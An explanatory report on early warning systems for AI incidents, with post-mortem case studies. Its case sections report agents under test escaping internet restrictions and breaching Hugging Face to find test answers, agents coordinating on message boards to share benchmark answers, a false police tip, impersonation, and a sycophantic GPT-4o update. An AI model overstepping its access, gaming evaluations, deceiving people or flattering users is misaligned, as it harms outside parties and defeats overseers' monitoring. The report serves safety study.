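# Automated early warning systems for AI incidents in deployment

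## What counts as an AI incident, and what is early warning?

An early warning system for AI incidents collects signs of trouble from AI products already in use and notifies someone who can act while the harm is still small. These signals can include user complaints, social media posts and telemetry, which is the data a service records about how people use it and how it performs. Similar systems have long existed for storms, disease outbreaks, drug side effects and computer network break-ins, but those for AI are new and incomplete. Companies monitor their own products and a few outside organizations collect news reports, with little connection between the two efforts. Speed matters because one model can serve millions of people at once, so a fault can recur wherever the model is used.

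### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Much later work builds on definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, including their mental health; to the running of critical infrastructure such as a power grid; to human rights and other legally protected rights; or to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A *near miss* is an event that almost caused harm.

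An airline chatbot can illustrate all three terms. An incident occurs if the bot promises a refund, the airline refuses it, and the passenger loses money. A hazard exists if the bot is using last year's refund rules but no passenger has asked about refunds yet. A near miss occurs if a passenger is about to cancel her ticket because of the bot's promise, but a clerk corrects it first.

Writers disagree about whether near misses are incidents. Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards, while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also counts them as incidents, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The clerk's intervention would therefore be included in only some incident tallies. Sidhu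 and colleagues also say it is unsettled whether harm from one model to many people in separate places is one incident or many.

An incident can also be either a *failure*, in which the AI system does something that neither its maker nor its user wanted, or *misuse*, in which it does what a user wanted in order to cause harm. The OECD definition covers both, but they leave different traces. After a failure, the person harmed is often the user, who has good reason to complain, and the service's records may show error messages, abandoned sessions or a burst of undo commands. Someone who misuses the system has no reason to report it, and the victim may never have used the product. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million scam in which general-purpose AI played a part; the victim is probably the first to notice such a loss. The company behind the model may have the text of the requests and the pattern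 of the account's activity, but a careful offender will disguise both.

### The stages of a warning system

The path from a signal to a changed product has seven stages: collection, filtering, detection, triage, escalation, response and feedback. An invented case can illustrate them all. A small software vendor sells a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software by running commands on the customer's computer. The vendor rents the agent's language model from a large developer. On a Tuesday morning, the vendor releases an update. At 11:00 a customer tells the agent to tidy a project folder, and it deletes the only copy of her sales records. At 15:00 she writes to support that the tool has wiped her files.

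*Collection* combines her message with anything else that might be relevant, such as other support mail, public posts, and counts of how often the agent runs delete commands. Human reports matter even where the automatic records are good. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

*Filtering* discards anything unrelated to harm, such as billing questions, which removes most of the input. The filter is often a classifier, a program (today often a language model) that sorts items into categories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that finds incidents in the news. Out of roughly 1,000 AI-related news events a day, its language models keep between 10 and 30, depending on which of two published figures one uses. The customer's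 message passes the vendor's filter, though a cruder filter that searched for the phrase "data loss" might have missed it.

*Detection* is the judgement that the remaining signals together indicate a problem. The vendor has set a threshold of five similar complaints within 48 hours. The second complaint arrives at 20:00 on Tuesday and the fifth at 08:00 on Thursday, and the system then sends an *alert*, a notice to a person that signals have crossed the threshold. The engineer on duty does the *triage*, a first sorting by credibility and urgency. She checks the complaints against the session records and finds that one customer had deleted his own files. The other four cases are real and began after the update, and two of those customers have no backup.

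She doesn't have the authority to withdraw a release, so she passes the alert to the head of product, who does. This is *escalation*. In more serious cases it can also involve an outside body, sometimes because the law requires it. The *response* begins at 11:00 on Thursday. The head of product withdraws the update, orders a change so that the agent asks before deleting anything, and has the support team write to every customer who installed the faulty version.

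*Feedback* comes last and is easy to skip once the urgency has passed. The team works out that a threshold of two complaints would have raised the alert 36 hours earlier, and adopts that threshold for complaints that mention deleted files. The lower threshold will also produce more alerts about customers who deleted their own files.

### How to measure one

The vendor's *detection delay*, the time from the first deletion until someone able to act knew about it, was 48 hours. Four hours passed before anyone complained, another 41 before the complaints reached the threshold, and three while the alert moved between people. A faster engineer would have made little difference. Some harms have no clear beginning from which to measure this delay. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of psychological harm from conversations with chatbots, which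 can go on at a low level across a large population.

Other measures compare what the system flagged with what happened. Suppose the vendor receives 1,000 complaints about lost files over a year, and someone later checks every one.

| | Agent deleted the files | Agent did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged the complaint | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| System did not flag it | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

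The *base rate* is how common the event is among all the cases examined (200 of 1,000, or 20%). *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real events that the system flags (160 of 200, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags (80 of 800, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real (160 of 240, or about 67%). People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flagged cases that are false, which here is 80 of 240, or about 33%.

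Anyone who follows up the flagged complaints can calculate precision. Sensitivity is harder to calculate, because the table includes the 40 missed cases only because someone checked the complaints the system didn't flag. An independent record like this is called *ground truth*, and for many AI harms nobody has one.

The table also doesn't show how dangerous the agent is, because it leaves out how much people used it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines *exposure* as the opportunity for harm, which might mean sessions run, conversations held or miles driven. The paper argues that a raw count of incidents mixes up people's readiness to report, the amount of use, and the harm done per unit of use. If confirmed deletions rise from 200 to 300 a year while sessions rise from one million to three million, deletions per million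 sessions fall by half. If the vendor adds a button for reporting problems, the count may go up even though the agent hasn't changed.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) places the early-warning stage at the point where a type of incident has begun to appear occasionally, at a very low rate relative to exposure (the amount of use), without sustained growth. Before that point the count is zero, but according to the paper, this may reflect poor detection rather than an absence of harm.

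### Who could run such a system

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information available after a model's release into data on how the model is integrated and used, data on how particular applications are used, and data on impacts and incidents. No single party holds all of this information.

The model's developer sees the widest range of its use. In the invented case, the large company that rents out the model might notice delete commands rising across many coding tools at once, which no single vendor could do. But it would not know that a deleted folder held the only copy of somebody's sales records. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem in a more serious setting, where a developer may see its model helping someone with a weapon and never learn the outcome, because the harm happens outside the developer's systems. A developer that publishes its model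 for download also can't see how people use those copies, since anyone can run one privately. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety documents of 11 developers and found that six explicitly describe monitoring outputs, while only two explicitly describe a way to trace outputs or activity downstream. The companies may do more than they publish.

A company that deploys the model in its own product, like the vendor, is closer to the harm. It knows what permissions the agent had, and it gets the complaints. In a European Commission poll on consumer products in general, cited by Wei and Heim, people with a problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. But the vendor sees only what happens to its own customers, and may be unable to tell whether the fault is in its update or in the model, which its competitors also use.

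An outside observatory can compare companies and notice the same failure in rival products, but it depends on what becomes public. The OECD's monitor draws on reputable news outlets, so the vendor's bad update would appear there only if one of them covered it. The monitor also processes events from one to four days earlier, so the update might well be over by then. Mengesha and colleagues add that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events in English-language reports over slow, diffuse harm. Accepting direct reports would help, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a framework that lets anyone submit one.

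Governments can compel companies to hand over what they know, but for now they mostly lack this information. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) says private companies hold most information about how AI systems perform after release, and policymakers don't have access to it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents and found that, at the end of August 2026, about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risk signals, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

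*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that evaluators who depend financially on the companies they assess reproduce those companies' conflicts of interest. That is a fair concern about leaving early warning to developers and vendors, but independent parties lack the data. For a fast failure like the file deletions, the vendor is probably the only party that could know within hours. The developer is more likely to notice misuse spread thinly across many products, if anyone does.

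### Why testing before release leaves a gap

Good tests before release prevent incidents, but they can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files once in 100,000 sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of finding no such deletions, while a product with a million sessions a day will produce about ten of them daily. Testers also try only what they can think of, and Sidhu and colleagues point to unanticipated uses, hostile attacks and behaviour that emerges only after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives dependency on an AI system and the displacement of skills as examples of harms that accumulate over time and that only continuous monitoring can observe.

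Stanford HAI holds that the most serious risks of advanced AI often emerge only after deployment, which is hard to verify while so few people can see the data. It is easier to accept the weaker claim in *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) that tests before release are useful but insufficient on their own. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm.

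Current arrangements cover near misses least well. Mature high-risk industries collect reports of them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. A lot of evidence is lost as a result, because near misses can be far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It is unknown whether AI incidents have similar proportions. Still, for every customer of the coding agent who lost her only copy, there may have been several who restored the folder from a backup and told nobody. They had experienced the same failure, and their reports could have reached the vendor on Tuesday afternoon.

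The difficulty is getting people to send such reports. In American aviation, a NASA scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because NASA does not regulate airlines and the regulator can rarely use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim note that when the American railways tried a version of it, 23 of 800 companies took part. They suspect that AI developers, who compete hard and disclose little, could be just as difficult to recruit.

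## How have AI incidents been noticed so far?

The best evidence on how people notice AI incidents comes from post-mortems, the accounts that companies publish after a failure. Those with usable dates describe either product changes that made a model worse for its users or AI agents that acted on someone else's website or network. Most of the agent cases happened in testing or training, before any release, but the systems the agents reached were real. Some of the product failures did little more than waste users' time and are borderline as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, but the companies documented them almost day by day.

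### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to staff. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

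Three days is quick compared with the cases below, but OpenAI had some warning before the release. It had run an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and staff compare their reactions with other users'. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The results were good, and so were those of the automated tests. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns.

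OpenAI's A/B test results were misleading because people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so a more sycophantic model can get better ratings. Any warning system built on user ratings has the same problem. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same misleading ratings more precisely. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, so the A/B test partly measured what the model had been trained to improve.

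OpenAI concluded that testers' doubts should be able to block a release even when the A/B figures look good. We can't tell from one case how well that rule would work. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and testers may also have felt uneasy about some that caused no trouble. It seems safer to treat unease as a reason to investigate. With a few days to work out what felt off, someone might have written the missing test.

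### Complaints with more than one cause

The sycophancy incident had one cause, an update, and staff were already watching for its effects. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a harder problem in the summer of 2025. According to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault that began on 5 August sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. Users began complaining early in the month, but Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing their complaints from normal variation in feedback.

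Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August as the complaints persisted. It fixed the faults in stages between 2 and 16 September, except on one outside cloud platform, where the repair took longer.

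A figure like 0.8% of requests can understate how many people a fault affects. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did have at least one message misrouted during the incident, but that figure includes the worse period at the end of August, and the chances weren't independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. As a result, Anthropic received contradictory reports.

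The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, and together they looked like a general, random decline. Anthropic's own tests didn't detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also slowed the inquiry by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Most users would presumably want to keep those controls, but with them in place engineers learn less from a complaint posted in public than from one sent through the feedback button with the conversation attached.

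When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because the change was routine maintenance. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. Plotting a simple log of every change against the daily number of complaints might have helped, as might statistical methods for telling a small rise from ordinary variation.

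Much the same thing happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about a month of complaints to three separate changes:

- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
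- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of the code. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Again the changes affected different users at different times, and the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the faults. Many staff were using a version built for testing new features instead of the one customers had, and two unrelated experiments hid the 26 March bug. That bug had already passed several human and automated code reviews, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic gives credit to users who sent in specific reports or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

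The 4 March change is different because nothing malfunctioned. Anthropic had chosen faster but slightly weaker answers and told users so in the product. Complaints revealed that many customers would have chosen otherwise, which tests of the model's ability could not have shown. The instruction to keep answers short is the only one of the three changes that staff caught with a test. They removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The instruction had passed weeks of narrower testing, and staff ran the broader set only because users had complained.

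After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. These may have been of limited use in 2026, when the faults were in the products built around the model and did not affect the API, which other companies use to access the model.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts weeks before the company understood what was happening. OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased research model, could hack. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but some of them reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them pass the test.

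OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared software server and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test, found that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the server failed under the agents' activity. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and replaced it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within about a day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face.

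The 27 June responders' reaction was understandable, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. That innocent explanation was partly right. They also had no obvious category for agents in separate runs leaving each other notes. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the message board. It concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

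Hugging Face was the first to recognise that somebody was attacking a real company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a system that uses language models to sort through security telemetry for signs of trouble. A combination of these signs exposed the intrusion. The attackers had moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests, but does not prove, that the first alerts had waited for someone to read them.

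The company then used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Its first attempts failed because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the attack data, so it switched to a downloadable model that it could run on its own machines. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity connected with the research servers. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, but they still had no sign of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those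 credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company knew what had happened until they compared their findings.

Public accounts disagree about who discovered the breach. OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that its security team had found the activity internally. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the incident. The dates in the technical report largely reconcile these accounts. OpenAI found agents misbehaving on its own network but needed Hugging Face's information to recognise what they had done elsewhere.

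The detection delay depends on which event counts as the start. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach nine days after the agents first extracted information from Hugging Face's internal systems, 12 days after they regained internet access, and 55 days after the internal team's observation in May. Hugging Face's own detection delay was at most five days from that first extraction.

### Incidents found by searching old records

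OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests (Fortune, 2026). Staff searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. On 30 July they reported three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live.

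The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found it in August in a further set of test runs with internet access, which they came across while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

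*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies a lack of real-time monitoring as a common factor in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. This fits Anthropic's incidents well but OpenAI's only partly, because OpenAI's security tools did raise alerts about the network. Anthropic has since built a classifier to check for escape attempts and unexpected internet access as they happen. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

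In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Among other things, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and gotten around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

An incident can leave a record and still go unnoticed, as happened in one case that became public that week. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information on a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when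 Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Marking the tip as spam kept a false lead from detectives, which arguably makes this a near miss, but it also meant that nobody at the police department had any reason to ask where the tip came from.

Outside researchers have searched public records too. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September, four of them reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an almost disused German-language wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to a web-search task. The first posts date from 24 May, and by 19 June a site administrator was deleting the agents' pages. The researchers infer from visits by internet addresses linked to OpenAI that the company found the wiki on 21 June, a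 day before the posting almost stopped. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's initial response that it could not comment meaningfully on a report it had not had the chance to review.

In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues used data from a Portuguese web archive and a website-scanning service to identify agents aggressively probing government sites, including two crude, failed hacking attempts. The researchers found no sign that the agents had obtained anything that wasn't already public.

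### How long recognition took

The table lists the dated cases by start date, with the detection delay in brackets. "By" marks the latest possible date when the exact date is unknown.

| Incident | Start | First signal | Recognised (delay) | Fixed or contained | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers' unease before release | 27 April (3 days) | Rollback began 28 April | OpenAI's testers, vaguely |
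| Claude infrastructure faults | 5 August 2025 | Complaints in early August | Late August (about 3 weeks) | 2–16 September, later on one platform | Users |
| Claude's access to an outside organisation's systems | January 2026 | Transcripts reviewed in August | August (about 7 months) | Anthropic notified those affected by 9 September | Anthropic staff |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon after | By 7 April (up to 34 days) | 7 April | Users |
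| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Complaints of forgetfulness | By 10 April (up to 15 days) | 10 April | Users |
| Claude Code, short answers | 16 April 2026 | 3% drop in one test | By 20 April (up to 4 days) | 20 April | Anthropic staff, prompted by complaints |
| Agents' posts on a wiki | 24 May 2026 | Unwanted pages, by 19 June | 21 June, by the researchers' inference (28 days) | Posting nearly stopped 22 June | Probably the site's administrator |
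| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Earlier alerts at OpenAI, from 27 June | Hugging Face by 16 July (up to 5 days), OpenAI on 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face removed the intruders by 16 July | Hugging Face |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Form marked as spam | By 7 October (up to 81 days) | Tip never reached detectives | Anthropic |

People outside the developer were the first to notice about half of these cases, as well as others that are harder to date. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, all between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, which IST also describes, an agent used invented identities to press an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The project's human maintainer spotted the attempt and refused. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026),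 the research group Epoch AI describes three events in October 2026. During tests involving another company, Trajectory Labs, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but they reached no private data.

These outsiders could see a symptom but usually not its cause. A Claude user who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether it came from a faulty server or from normal variation in the model's answers. Hugging Face could describe its attacker in detail but couldn't identify it. The wiki's administrator may have mistaken the agents' pages for ordinary spam. The developers had records they could have used to identify the cause, but they didn't know to look. Outside reports are therefore most useful when they contain something a developer can match against its own records, such as the time of a bad answer, a copy of the conversation or a stolen credential.

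Better detection software would have shortened only some of the delays. It could probably have helped with the infrastructure faults of 2025, where complaints arrived for weeks before the investigation. In OpenAI's case, the software raised an alert on 27 June, but people decided to let the test continue. A more sensitive detector would not have helped with GPT-4o, because there was no measure of sycophancy for it to analyse.

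### Incidents that nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample, because they include only incidents that someone found and published. A list compiled at the end of July 2026 would have lacked the January incident, the wiki posts and the Philadelphia tip, although all three had already happened. Incidents that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing, so an average delay calculated from known cases will be too short. A list compiled today has the same problem with incidents from this autumn.

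Even when a developer notices an incident, it may not publish it, or may leave out details. If the researchers are right about the wiki, OpenAI knew of the posts in June, but the incident became public only when outsiders found it. The researchers also say that the reports OpenAI and METR published on 26 August about the Hugging Face breach do not explicitly mention the wiki incident. Anthropic's October report withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the cases harder for others to check.

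This filter probably also exaggerates how often outsiders notice incidents first. Hugging Face could publish what it had found without asking OpenAI, but a company that detects its own fault within an hour and quietly repairs it may never mention it. The cloud-service analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite used fuller records, in which few incidents would have merited a public post-mortem, and it apparently found that automated monitors caught more incidents than people did.

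OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the list, but they have published unusually detailed accounts, and a company that publishes nothing doesn't appear at all. The list therefore can't show whether these two companies have more incidents than their competitors. The known victims may also be unrepresentative. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it was an AI company that already used AI to defend itself, and that the full range of affected organisations remains unclear. A small firm with weaker monitoring might still not know that an agent had been in its systems.

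The most direct remedy is to search everything, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts. The scan found all four incidents that staff already knew about, but this is weak evidence of its sensitivity. A scan with an 80% chance of catching each such incident would find all four about 41% of the time. With a 50% chance, it would find all four only about 6% of the time, so the scan is unlikely to be very poor at catching incidents like these. These figures don't apply to other kinds of incidents, and the scan's first stage would have excluded any incident that left no trace of internet access.

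## What can reports from users show?

Users complain about whatever goes wrong for them, including faults nobody has written a test for, whereas Anthropic's scan of its transcripts could find only the kind of incident that staff had decided to look for. Users also know things that a developer's records leave out. Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, unless the people affected report them. But most people who suffer harm probably never report it, and many of the reports companies receive aren't about harm.

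### What each channel records

The customer whose coding agent deleted her sales records could have reported the deletion to the vendor in several ways. The quickest is a thumbs-down button, which records that one user disliked one answer. If the vendor stores the conversation with the rating, an engineer can find the delete command in it. Without the conversation, the rating might just mean that the agent was slow. She probably wouldn't have pressed the button, because at 11:00 the folder looked tidy and she hadn't yet noticed that the records were gone. Ratings reflect users' first impressions, which is also why flattering answers did so well in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o in April 2025.

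Some products have a feedback command that sends the whole session to the developer with the user's comments. Engineers can then see the user's instructions, the commands the agent ran and perhaps the software version. They can't see anything outside the session, such as whether the user had a backup.

A user who submits a support ticket will describe what she lost and ask for compensation, but she may leave out the time, the version and the session. A busy support worker may also file the ticket under refunds.

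Flaw reports usually come from outside researchers. Someone who finds that the agent deletes any folder with a space in its name can send the vendor the exact steps to reproduce the fault, possibly before a customer loses anything. The report won't show how often customers run into the fault. Researchers may worry that their testing breaks the product's terms of use. Bommasani and colleagues favour safe harbours, which legally protect outside evaluators who test in good faith.

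### What developers disclose

OpenAI accepts reports through flags in ChatGPT and a public web form. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful, biased or inaccurate answers by email or the thumbs-down button, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. Much less is public about how many reports arrive and what happens to them.

The most detailed disclosures exist because of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services handle illegal content. OpenAI's counts of user notices under this law measure allegations. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts each notice under the category the reporter chose, even if reviewers later decided that the problem was something else or closed the report without action.

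The handling times are also easy to misread. For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median time in each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose one subcategory has 900 reports that typically take an hour, and two others have ten reports each that typically take 72 hours. The published figure would be 72 hours, although most people waited about an hour.

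These notices concern illegal content and breaches of the company's terms. Neither category is a good fit for an incident in which a coding agent deletes a customer's files. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings stricter duties by January 2027. It is unclear whether those duties will produce better data on faults in the model itself.

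Outside the EU reports, the headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 cover government requests for data and the child-safety reports OpenAI sent to the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic's headline figures cover similar topics, plus banned accounts. Neither company's headline figures include complaints about what the models did.

Anthropic's figures on bans include one kind of user report, because a person who appeals is reporting a possible mistake by the company. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The 0.4% is not an error rate, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and some people whom Anthropic banned wrongly may have given up or opened another account. The number of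 appeals also doesn't show whether mistakes became more common. It rose elevenfold from the 35,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half of 2025, but bans rose more than sixteenfold, so appeals per ban fell.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles user reports by submitting 20 about harmful ChatGPT answers, such as fictional suicide notes produced for a 13-year-old user. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI replied to one, and the reply did not address the harmful content. The test was small, and staff may have read the other 19 reports. Still, users who get no reply have less reason to report the next problem.

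The volume of reports is part of the difficulty. At one point Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page warned of slower replies because a recent launch had brought in more email. New faults are also most likely just after a launch, so if staff read reports in order, the queue may be longest when an early warning would be most useful.

### How much goes unreported

Drug safety offers the best evidence on what user reports can show. Most countries rely partly on *spontaneous reporting*, in which doctors, patients and relatives choose to tell a drug company or an authority about a suspected side effect. To estimate how many reactions this system misses, researchers search intensively for reactions in a hospital or general practice, then check how many were reported to the authorities.

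*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Most serious reactions also went unreported. In five general-practice studies, people failed to report 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, they failed to report 95% of serious reactions.

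Even an obvious drug reaction may not reach the authorities. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. The same review cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report, so reporting evidently depends a great deal on local practice.

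There is therefore no standard factor for converting reports into cases. Twelve reports would represent about 67 cases if 82% of cases went unreported, and 600 if 98% did. The unreported share for AI products could be anywhere in that range or outside it, since a paying customer who has lost her files has a strong reason to complain, while someone who received slightly bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

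Under-reporting is a problem for early warning partly because its extent changes, so reports can rise when cases don't. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes a rise in European reports that seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions after a change in the law. News coverage can have a similar effect. When the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of muscle breakdown also increased for related drugs, according to Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. They add that recent studies have found such publicity less of a problem for detection than people once thought. But *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* warns that it's impossible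 to separate the effects of publicity, novelty and legal changes on the number of reports. A sudden rise in complaints about AI agents deleting files could likewise follow a bad update or a news story about one user's agent.

People also report only what they can perceive. A missing folder is obvious, but a job applicant rejected by a biased model sees only one rejection, and the bias appears only when someone compares many applicants. If a chatbot has gradually talked a user into a false belief, the user may still give it excellent ratings.

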